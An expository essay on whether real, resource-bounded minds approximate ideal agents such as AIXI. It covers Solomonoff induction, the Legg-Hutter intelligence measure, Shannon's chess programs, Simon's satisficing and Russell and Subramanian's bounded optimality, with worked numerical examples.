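# Are bounded minds approximations of an ideal intelligence? The debate over universal intelligence and goal-directed models of mind

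## The ideal agent, the bounded agent and four claims about how they relate

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a decision-maker with unlimited computing time and memory that scores highest on some stated measure of success. Every real mind, whether a person, an ant or a computer program, is a resource-bounded agent, with limited time, memory and data. Since the 1950s, researchers in AI, economics, psychology and philosophy have disagreed about how the two are related. Some think real minds are rough approximations of the ideal agent, or should become so. Others think intelligence consists in coping with limits, so a mind without limits is a different kind of thing. Researchers also disagree about goals, because the ideal agent has one by definition, while it is far from obvious that real minds have fixed goals.

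Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the disagreement among AI researchers to the often unstated question of whether intelligence is a single universal process or many kinds of competence with no common scale. They call the first view realism and the second pluralism, and treat them as ends of a spectrum. On the realist view, one can rank a dolphin, a person and a program by how closely each comes to the universal process.

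### Rewards, probabilities and programs

In the usual model, an agent chooses actions, and after each action an environment returns an observation (what the agent perceives) and a reward (a number for how good the agent's situation is). In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of a game with two fifty-cent coins. While the coins are in the air, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the next round begins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward.

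With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Guessing "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and either of the other guesses earns 25. This average is the expected reward, calculated by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding the results. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of money. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter because they affect the expected utility.

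A player may well not know whether the coins are fair. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for learning in that position. The philosopher Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, gives the formula, with h for a hypothesis and e for a piece of evidence:

$$P(h|e) = \frac{P(e|h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the player starts out 90% sure that the coins are fair and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are crooked, each landing heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up. Crooked coins do that 81% of the time and fair coins 25%, so the probability that the coins are crooked rises from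 10% to about 26%. "One" is still the better guess, with an expected reward of 42 cents against 40 for "two". After a second pair of heads, the probability that the coins are crooked is about 54%, and a player who maximises expected reward switches to "two", which is now worth 55 cents against 33 for "one".

All of this depends on the prior, which evidence alone never supplies. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious next number is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Anyone who prefers 10 has given the simpler rule more weight beforehand. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, assigns a prior weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight for those that shorter programs can produce. The Legg-Hutter score grades any agent by its expected reward across all these environments, weighted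 the same way.

No computer of any size can run AIXI exactly, because its prior depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and that length is incomputable. A function is computable if some program returns its correct value for every input after a finite number of steps, and no program does this for the length of the shortest program. Other ideals are computable but impractical, because they require checking a finite but extremely long list of cases. People use the phrase "unlimited computing power" for both kinds of ideal, but a large enough machine could do exactly what an ideal agent of the second kind does, whereas machines can only approach AIXI.

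### Four claims and a route planner

Someone who says that real minds approximate an ideal agent may mean any of four things. The ceiling claim is that no agent scores higher than the ideal agent on the stated measure. The convergence claim is that well-built agents come arbitrarily close to the ideal agent as their resources grow. The guidance claim is that making a bounded agent's reasoning more like the ideal agent's makes it better. The description claim is that treating actual minds as imperfect versions of the ideal agent explains them well. These claims are distinct, as the example of a route planner shows, but it is easy to mistake an argument for one as support for another.

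In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 places in the United States, starting and ending in Chicago. An ideal planner would measure every possible route and choose the shortest. Cook (2017), in *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*, counts the routes. There are 32 choices for the first stop after Chicago, then 31 for the next, and so on. Each route is the same length in both directions, so Cook halves the product. This gives (n − 1)!/2 routes for n places, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵ for 33. If the fastest supercomputer of 2009 could check 1,457 trillion routes per second, as Cook imagines, it would need nearly three trillion years to check them all (Cook prints 28 trillion, which seems to be a tenfold error).

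The ceiling claim is trivially true here, because no planner can find a route shorter than the shortest one. It would be true even if no real planner ever came close to that route, or if every attempt to imitate the ideal planner failed badly.

Unlike a route planner, which already has the map, an agent that has to learn about its environment can be ideal and still lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" wins the note and answering "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who had not noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. The ceiling claim for AIXI is therefore about averages. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not collect the highest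 reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

The convergence claim holds for a planner that works down the list of routes and returns the best one so far when time runs out, because with enough time it reaches the ideal planner's answer. But it is a dreadful planner. If it lists the routes in alphabetical order, an hour on Cook's supercomputer is enough to rearrange only the last twenty stops or so, leaving the first dozen in the order they had in the first route. Almost any rule of thumb that uses the map would do better, such as driving to the nearest place not yet visited. That rule does not converge, however. It finishes in an instant, and a faster machine would produce the same route, which is usually not the shortest. One can reply that a planner using this rule is not "well-built", but then the claim depends heavily on what "well-built"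 means, since the rule may be just right for a driver who leaves in a minute.

AIXI has a similar gap. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, report that some algorithms approximate AIXI "from below" and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains. Convergence towards AIXI also doesn't settle how well AIXI itself performs in its actual environment. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it comes to perform optimally wherever a general agent can, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally in the environment it is in.

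The list-and-stop planner also shows that the guidance claim fails, at least in its crudest form, because imitating the ideal planner takes time away from methods that work. Defenders of the ideal accept this. Genewein and colleagues write that giving naive brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and they attribute the breakthroughs to more efficient search. A more careful guidance claim would be limited to the ideal agent's principles (prefer simple hypotheses, update by Bayes's formula, look ahead) and would exclude its exhaustive procedure. The route-planning example gives no reason to reject that version.

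Even the crude version is true on a small enough problem. A round trip of six stops has only 60 possible routes, and someone who drives it out of habit might save some petrol by comparing all 60. The guidance claim holds for that person, but the description claim fails because the habit doesn't resemble a search through routes. For the list-and-stop planner, the description claim holds, since "an exhaustive search, cut short" is exactly what it does, but the guidance claim fails because making it search more exhaustively is bad advice.

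### Close in score or close in procedure

An agent can be near the ideal by scoring nearly as well as the ideal agent or by running a shortened version of the ideal agent's procedure. The list-and-stop planner runs a shortened version but scores far worse, while the best route planners score nearly as well using a very different procedure.

In March 2025 Cook and three colleagues finished proving which walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars is the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, and notes that newspapers keep calling far smaller problems impossible because they assume every tour must be checked. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds an hour after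 receiving the table of walking times. He used a heuristic program, which looks for good tours but doesn't guarantee finding the best. By the next day he had merged 47 such tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was later proved to be the shortest possible. The first hour's tour was therefore about 0.09% too long, which is less than four hours on a walk of 178 days.

The proof took much longer, three months and roughly 44 years of processor time, but it also avoided going through the tours one by one. The team gave every link between two bars a number from 0 to 1, so that a solution could use half a link, and required the numbers at each bar to add up to two. Every real tour obeys that rule, so the shortest fractional solution cannot be longer than the shortest tour, and its length is a floor. Adding further rules that all real tours obey raises the floor. When adding rules was no longer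 enough, the team split the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that do not, and repeated the process on each part. After 2,121 subproblems the floor had reached the length of Helsgaun's tour, which proved that no tour was shorter. These methods score exactly as well as the ideal planner, but it would be wrong to describe them as a less thorough check of every route.

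When computer scientists call a solution an approximation, they usually mean that its value is close to the best possible value. Kwisthout (2015) explains that an approximation algorithm typically guarantees a solution whose value is within some bound of the best. Kwisthout studies a standard problem in probabilistic reasoning, roughly that of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, which is in general intractable even to approximate.

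In the study of the mind, "approximation" often comes to refer to a procedure. Levy discusses models in which people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a rough mental simulation, in principle many times, and estimating the probability of collapse from the results. But the modellers suppose that people run "only one or a few samples", where a physicist using the same technique would run vastly more. The procedure is Bayesian in form, but its answers can be far from correct. In one experiment people judged it more probable that the tower would fall *and* the red bricks land in front of the blue ones than that the tower would fall at all, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. Levy concludes that even if a model contains an approximation to Bayes's formula, it doesn't follow that the mind approximates Bayes. The algorithm is called an approximation because of its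 use in physics or statistics, under conditions in which it does come close.

The ceiling claim doesn't depend on how close an agent is to the ideal in either score or procedure, and the convergence claim is only about closeness in score. According to the guidance claim, an agent whose procedure is closer to the ideal will also score closer to it. People make the description claim about both score and procedure, but evidence that a creature scores well is weak evidence about its procedure.

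### Where the goal comes from

The goal-directed model, the view that a mind is best understood as choosing means to separately given goals, also has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, the behaviour can be described as the pursuit of a goal, and nothing more is claimed. On the stronger reading, the agent contains a stable representation of the goal, and this representation causes the behaviour. The software behind the Korean tour fits the stronger reading for as long as it runs, because total walking time is an explicit quantity in the program and a different quantity would have produced a different tour.

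A desert ant is a harder case. It finds its way back to the nest by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. An observer can call this path planning, so the weak form fits. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, a realist would say that ants and people have different solutions to one abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. A pluralist would reply that the problem exists only in the analyst's description, and that the observer has attributed a human goal to the ant.

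The goal-directed model usually arrives together with the ideal agent, because an agent can only be ideal by some measure. Whoever defines the ideal agent has to choose a quantity for it to maximise before it acts. Legg and Hutter decided against building a particular goal into each agent, since every agent would then have just one. They used a reward signal instead. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore covers only agents that maximise an external reward, and looks for a version that would accept a much wider class of utility functions. Such an agent could have almost any goal, but the goal would still come from outside its reasoning.

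None of this commits anyone to the strong form. Legg and Hutter say outright that they do not care about an agent's internal structure, provided that it performs well. Concluding from their definition that capable minds contain a fixed goal requires a further argument, and some people doubt the conclusion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, suggested that a highly intelligent real system might be unable to run strictly on explicit goals, because pursuing them takes so much computation.

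The two sides have answered each other directly on the older question of limits. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter, responding to an earlier version of that definition, call adding resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone found a way around them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that limits are a defining feature of intelligence, and that a system with limited resources is "not necessarily converging" to one with unlimited resources as it gets more of them.

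## Perfect play and the best program for a given machine, 1950 to 1995

In chess, the ideal agent is easy to define. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gave the procedure. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game. Every line ends, because the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The player marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards. Each earlier position gets whichever mark is best for the side to move among the positions one move later. Once the current position is marked, the player knows whether it is won and which move to make.

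Nobody will ever run this procedure. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game has about 10¹²⁰ lines. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the correct result from these figures is about 10¹⁰⁶ years).

Shannon proposed that real machines search the same tree to a fixed depth, say three moves for each side. Hardly any lines of play have ended by then, so there are almost no marks to work back from. Shannon replaced the marks with estimates from an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. The example in the paper counts material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move, then subtracts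 the opponent's total. The program works backwards from these numbers as the ideal player does from the marks, taking the highest number on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

The practical program therefore uses the ideal player's backward reasoning, and would also play perfectly if it could search every line to the end. But Shannon based its evaluation function on the maxims of good players, which are generalisations from many games, with many exceptions. A perfect player doesn't need this function, because for such a player the smallest winning advantage is as good as being a queen ahead. Shannon joked that two perfect players would sit down, look at the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw. The evaluation function is meant to measure the difference between an easy win and a hard one, which matters only to players who can make mistakes.

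Shannon also expected the shortened search to play badly. Three moves a side come to about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at a microsecond per position, and the program would spend most of that time on pointless lines. It might also stop to evaluate halfway through an exchange of queens. By contrast, a chess master in an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot examined 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move. So Shannon suggested an improved program that follows checks, captures and threats further than other moves, and evaluates only when the position has settled. He wanted its strategy to be "matched to the capacities and weakness of the computer", which was fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, rather than to imitate masters. This standard differs from closeness to perfect play, though Shannon didn't define it.

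### Simon's house seller

The economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) made a similar complaint about theories of human choice. Economists assumed an "economic man" who knows the options, has a stable ranking of their consequences and can calculate which option is best. Such a person must put a definite value on every possible outcome, compare all the outcomes and know their probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. Some choices may have no common scale for comparing the options, as when one job has the better salary and another the better climate.

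Simon instead described a person who looks for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level. It rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The procedure soon became known as satisficing. Simon thought that chess players similarly look for a move that leads to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. In two middle-game positions that he tried, there were about 10²⁴ possible lines of eight moves by each side, but this kind of search had to examine fewer than 100.

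One could object that the seller is really maximising, with the threshold set at the best possible level. Simon worked out in an appendix how to calculate that threshold. On any day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best thresholds from then on. Suppose there is one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. Waiting for day three is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the threshold for day two. Waiting for day two is worth $16,000, because the seller has a one-in-three chance of getting $18,000 and can otherwise expect $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore turn down $15,000 on day one.

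The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which real sellers don't know. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers, without calculating any probabilities.

This was a fairly mild attack on the ideal as an account of how people choose. Simon still described human reasoning as an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the kind economists assumed, which is a version of the description claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wrote in 1957 that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", and in these early writings he kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice.

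### Counting the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good also kept that standard, but in a September 1951 lecture, published as *Rational Decisions*, he pointed out that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in saving. He later distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary maximisation of expected utility, from type II, which is maximisation "taking into account deliberation costs".

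An example by the statistician Leonard Savage, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Ordinary expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, including the digit, so they would have to compute it even if that cost more than the prize. If the prize is $10, a blind guess is worth $1 on average, so a type II agent computes the digit only if that costs less than $9. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

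A type II agent and a satisficer may stop searching at the same moment, but they need different information to do so. The type II agent stops because it expects further search to take more time and effort than the gain is worth, so it needs estimates of both. The satisficer needs only to recognise that an option is good enough. Simon's central argument was that people generally don't know how much time and effort further search will take. Many economists still followed Good in treating limited reasoning as maximisation under constraints.

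The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian raised a further difficulty in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A type II chess program with a time limit for each move examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find in that time. But working out which positions those are also takes computation, often more than choosing the move does. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for deciding when to look further, which was nearly practical but far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian couldn't see how a type II agent could justify such a rule if only the present decision counts. The rule has to be justified by how well it works over many decisions, which means assessing the program rather than a single decision.

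### Bounded optimality

That is the step Russell and Subramanian took. An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of observations. V(f, **E**) is its expected utility across a set of environments **E**, each with a probability. A perfectly rational agent has the function

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

where argmax picks out whatever gives the largest value. AIXI is an ideal of this sort, with its own choice of environments and weights. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program

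$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where M is a particular machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. Both definitions use the same utility and the same environments. What changes is the set of candidates, from every conceivable function to the functions that some program on this machine produces.

Time is part of both definitions, because f specifies what the agent does at every moment, including while it is still computing. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but runs out of time is therefore not perfectly rational. Russell and Subramanian call it calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late. By contrast, some program must be the best that a given computer can run under tournament rules. A computer with eight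 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and although nobody knows which plays best, the machine could run it. The definition does not require this program to contain a representation of its goal, since the utility function belongs to whoever is judging the design.

Russell and Subramanian studied a much simpler case in which they could prove results about optimal programs. The program is a list of decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the expected reward for acting on its answer. The machine runs them in order and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. If the deadline is known, the optimal program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the reward by c, the optimal program is the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct. If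 the deadline is unpredictable, a sequence of procedures can be better than any one of them.

Their example is a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. They simulated 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and assumed that a network running for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), so a one-second network is right 59% of the time and a five-second network 99%. The optimal program runs a quick network first, so that it has an answer if the next letter comes early, and then runs slower ones. At the best speed for the sorter, about six letters a minute, it scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware, mainly because it rejected fewer letters. When letters arrived more irregularly, its score hardly changed and its advantage over the best single network grew. The gain is modest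 and the accuracy curve is assumed, but under these assumptions no other sequence of these networks can do better.

Strict optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. It ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms. A program l has the property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

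$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here V* is a program's worst score in environments of complexity n, and kM is machine M made k times faster. In their words, such a program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs better hardware.

With this definition they could build a program that works under any time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times faster, this universal program always has an answer at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. Suppose another program answers at time t, between 2^(j−1) and 2^j units. The program designed for the deadline 2^j is at least as good, and running everything up to the end of that program takes less than 2^(j+1) units, which is less than 4t.

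Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three procedures, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The deadline can fall at any moment in a ten-second period. An optimal program runs the first two procedures and produces answers after 2 and 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine produces the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, even though it wastes some time running the weakest procedure twice. If answers lose value with delay but there is no deadline, the universal program needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it a quality threshold, which they call an aspiration level, as Simon did. With the right threshold, a satisficer can be optimal up to a constant factor in speed.

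### A planner and a rule of thumb

We can test some of the claims about ideal and bounded agents using only the rule for delay, which is to choose the highest q − ct. Suppose each second of delay subtracts 5 points. Before that deduction, a full planner scores 100 but needs 10 seconds, while a rule of thumb scores 80 and needs 1 second. If the planner is stopped after 1 second, it has only a poor plan, which scores 30 before the deduction.

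| Program | Net value on the slow machine | Net value on a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Rule of thumb | 80 − 5 = 75 | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 |
| Planner stopped after 1 second | 30 − 5 = 25 | 95, because it finishes |

The rule of thumb is the best program on the slow machine, while the full planner is best on the fast machine. The rule of thumb is not a shortened planner, and the shortened planner is the worst of the three on the slow machine. Running the rule of thumb before the planner doesn't help either, because the combination takes 11 seconds and nets 45.

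The planner that worked through routes in alphabetical order was a bad design on any realistic machine, but the full planner here is bounded-optimal on the fast machine. Even so, a slow machine that ran as much of it as time allowed would lose 50 points. So the guidance claim doesn't follow from the ceiling claim, or from the fact that a design wins when resources are plentiful.

The example doesn't show how often the guidance claim fails, because the 30 is made up. If the planner had a plan worth more than 80 after one second, cutting it short would be right. Russell and Subramanian suspected that programs built to give the right answer eventually are often poor starting points for bounded optimality, but they said this was unproven. The example is also compatible with the more careful guidance claim, which recommends the ideal agent's principles and not its procedure, because it doesn't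 explain why the rule of thumb earns 80.

The ceiling claim still holds. An ideal agent would act on the best plan at once and get the full 100, and no program on either machine gets that much. No program on any machine can outscore the ideal agent, because whatever function the program produces is already among the candidates for f_opt.

The convergence claim also holds here for scores. On a machine s times faster than the slow one, the planner nets 100 − 50/s, which approaches 100 as s grows. But the best design changes abruptly. The rule of thumb nets 80 − 5/s and stays ahead until the machine is 2.25 times faster, when the planner overtakes it. On a machine twice as fast as the slow one, the best score is closer to the ideal agent's, but an engineer would still have no reason to build a planner.

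The looser, asymptotic standard does not capture this switch. The planner needs a machine only twice as fast to match the rule of thumb's 75, so it meets that standard. If the planner's running time doubled with every stop added to a route while the rule of thumb stayed quick, no fixed speed-up would be enough for all routes, and the planner would fail the looser standard too.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with limited memory can outscore two unlimited reasoners. In each round, a player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists for players with limited memory. The limited players' higher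 score is consistent with the ceiling claim, which compares agents in the same environment. Each player is part of the other's environment, so replacing both players changes the environment each one faces.

### Finding the best program

One objection is that finding the best chess program that fits in eight megabytes looks much harder than choosing a chess move. Russell and Subramanian agree that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to reach for anything more complicated than their lists. Even for these lists, n procedures give up to 2ⁿ sequences to consider. Their algorithm avoids trying them all by building a table of partial solutions, in time proportional to n² multiplied by the total running time of the procedures. But John Binder showed that any method that can only query the probabilities of the deadline point by point needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

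One answer is that a designer can find the program beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to. The designer's effort is then spread over every later decision, whereas Good's type II agent has to do its extra thinking each time. On the slow machine, the rule of thumb gains 25 over the full planner at every decision. If a designer needs an hour to find the rule, and that hour also loses 5 a second, the total loss is 18,000, which the rule makes up after 720 decisions. For a single decision, the loss would far exceed the gain. Russell and Subramanian note that the two standards coincide when someone designs an agent for one decision in one situation.

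A learning algorithm can do part of the designer's job. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the algorithm finds procedures within ε of the best available, and estimates their quality to within δ, the resulting program very probably falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. Psychologists later made a related assumption about people in an approach called resource-rational analysis.

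In that proof, though, the learning happens outside the agent. An agent that has to improve its own program while it works must decide how long to spend improving it, and then how long to spend on that decision. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem. One response is to weaken the norms of rationality, and another is to count an act as rational if the thinking behind it was. Thorstad prefers to assess the act and the thinking separately. None of these responses determines which program the agent should run. The bounded-optimal program is an ideal for such an agent too, since the agent could run it but may not have the time or computing power to find it.

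## Universal intelligence and its computable versions, 1964 to 2011

Shannon's perfect chess player knows the rules of chess, and Russell and Subramanian's optimal programs are optimal for a given set of environments with given probabilities. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has no such information, so AIXI uses a prior over computable environments. The theory behind this prior began in the 1960s as an account of prediction, and its strongest theorems are still about prediction.

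### Weighing hypotheses by length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short loop can print. Such strings are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Critics of AIXI later stressed the importance of that constant.

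The measure carries the name of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently in 1963–64. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff had found it first. He wanted a general method of prediction, and Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave sequences prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. One can picture the machine reading coin flips as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the probability that the output starts with x is

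$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where x* stands for any output beginning with x. Predicting the next bit means comparing ξ for the two ways in which the string could continue.

Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. The shortest continues with a 0 and the others with a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 32/41, or 78%. If a 1 comes instead, the shortest program no longer fits the data, and the 12-bit program has eight ninths of the remaining weight. Solomonoff induction does this with every program at once, and this is the only way it learns.

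### A finite total of error

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered few rigorous results. The first estimate of the method's error came 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Let μ be the true source of the bits, which may be random, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. Write μₜ for the true probability that bit t is a 0, given the bits before it, and ξₜ for the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. Then, up to an additive constant that depends on the reference machine,

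$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

where **E** is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347. This is the total for an infinite sequence. On average, then, the prediction can be wrong by 0.5 or more at most 1,386 times, and by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, however long the sequence lasts. (Some texts print the bound without the 2, because they add up the squared errors on both symbols.)

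The reason is easiest to see for a source with no randomness. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, that program always stays in the mixture, so the probability of the actual sequence under the mixture never falls below 2^(−1000). This probability is the product of the probabilities given to each bit in turn. Whenever the wrong bit is given the higher probability, the right one gets 50% or less, and the product at least halves. This can happen at most 1,000 times, so a predictor that always picks the more probable bit makes at most 1,000 mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise states that the number of errors is of the order of the sequence's complexity. The bound on squared errors follows from the inequality (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a, where a is the probability given to the right bit. Summed over the sequence, the right-hand side is at most −½ ln 2^(−1000),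 or about 347.

When a source is random, even an informed predictor, one given the true probabilities, makes mistakes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the main exposition of AIXI, bounds how many more Solomonoff induction makes. Suppose the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the informed predictor is wrong a tenth of the time. In a million predictions, the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors and Solomonoff induction makes at most about 18,000 more. In a hundred million predictions, the excess is at most 168,000, or 0.17% of the predictions.

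These guarantees are remarkable because they require only that the source be computable. However, they don't specify when the errors will occur, and they don't account for how much computation the predictions require. No program can compute ξ exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever without printing them.

### AIXI, term by term

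In prediction, the next bit doesn't depend on the guess. An agent's actions, by contrast, affect what it sees next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended Solomonoff's method to agents by considering programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards. The computer scientists Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the resulting agent in one line. At step t, AIXI's action is

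$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is how many steps the agent looks ahead. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum runs over programs q, each a possible environment. It includes only those that, given the agent's past actions and some imagined future ones, return exactly what the agent has observed so far and then a particular imagined future. Each program has Solomonoff's weight, so the sum measures how probable that future is. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.

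The alternating sums and maxima are Shannon's backward reasoning, except that on the environment's turns AIXI averages over what might happen instead of assuming the worst. On its own turns it takes the best action, as Shannon's chess player does. Hutter notes that AIXI comes to play as Shannon's player would against a perfect opponent, but can also exploit a weak one. The arg max then picks the first action of the best plan, and AIXI repeats the whole calculation after the next observation.

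AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, so the equation needs no separate rule for exploring. Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one of 20 bits and one of 21. The extra bit halves the longer program's weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of one third. Under both programs, a left button pays 50 cents. A right button pays a dollar if the longer program is true and nothing if the shorter one is. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, since the right button is worth only 33 cents on average. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left earns $5. Trying the right button once and then staying with the better one earns $10 a third of the time and $4.50 otherwise, an average of $6.33, so AIXI tries the right button first.

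### Why AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned the same weights into a score for any agent π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Every ten bits added to the length of an environment's shortest description divide its weight by 1,024. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only in chess, which has a small weight. A program that only keeps a table of which action followed which observation, and what reward came next, scores higher than Deep Blue.

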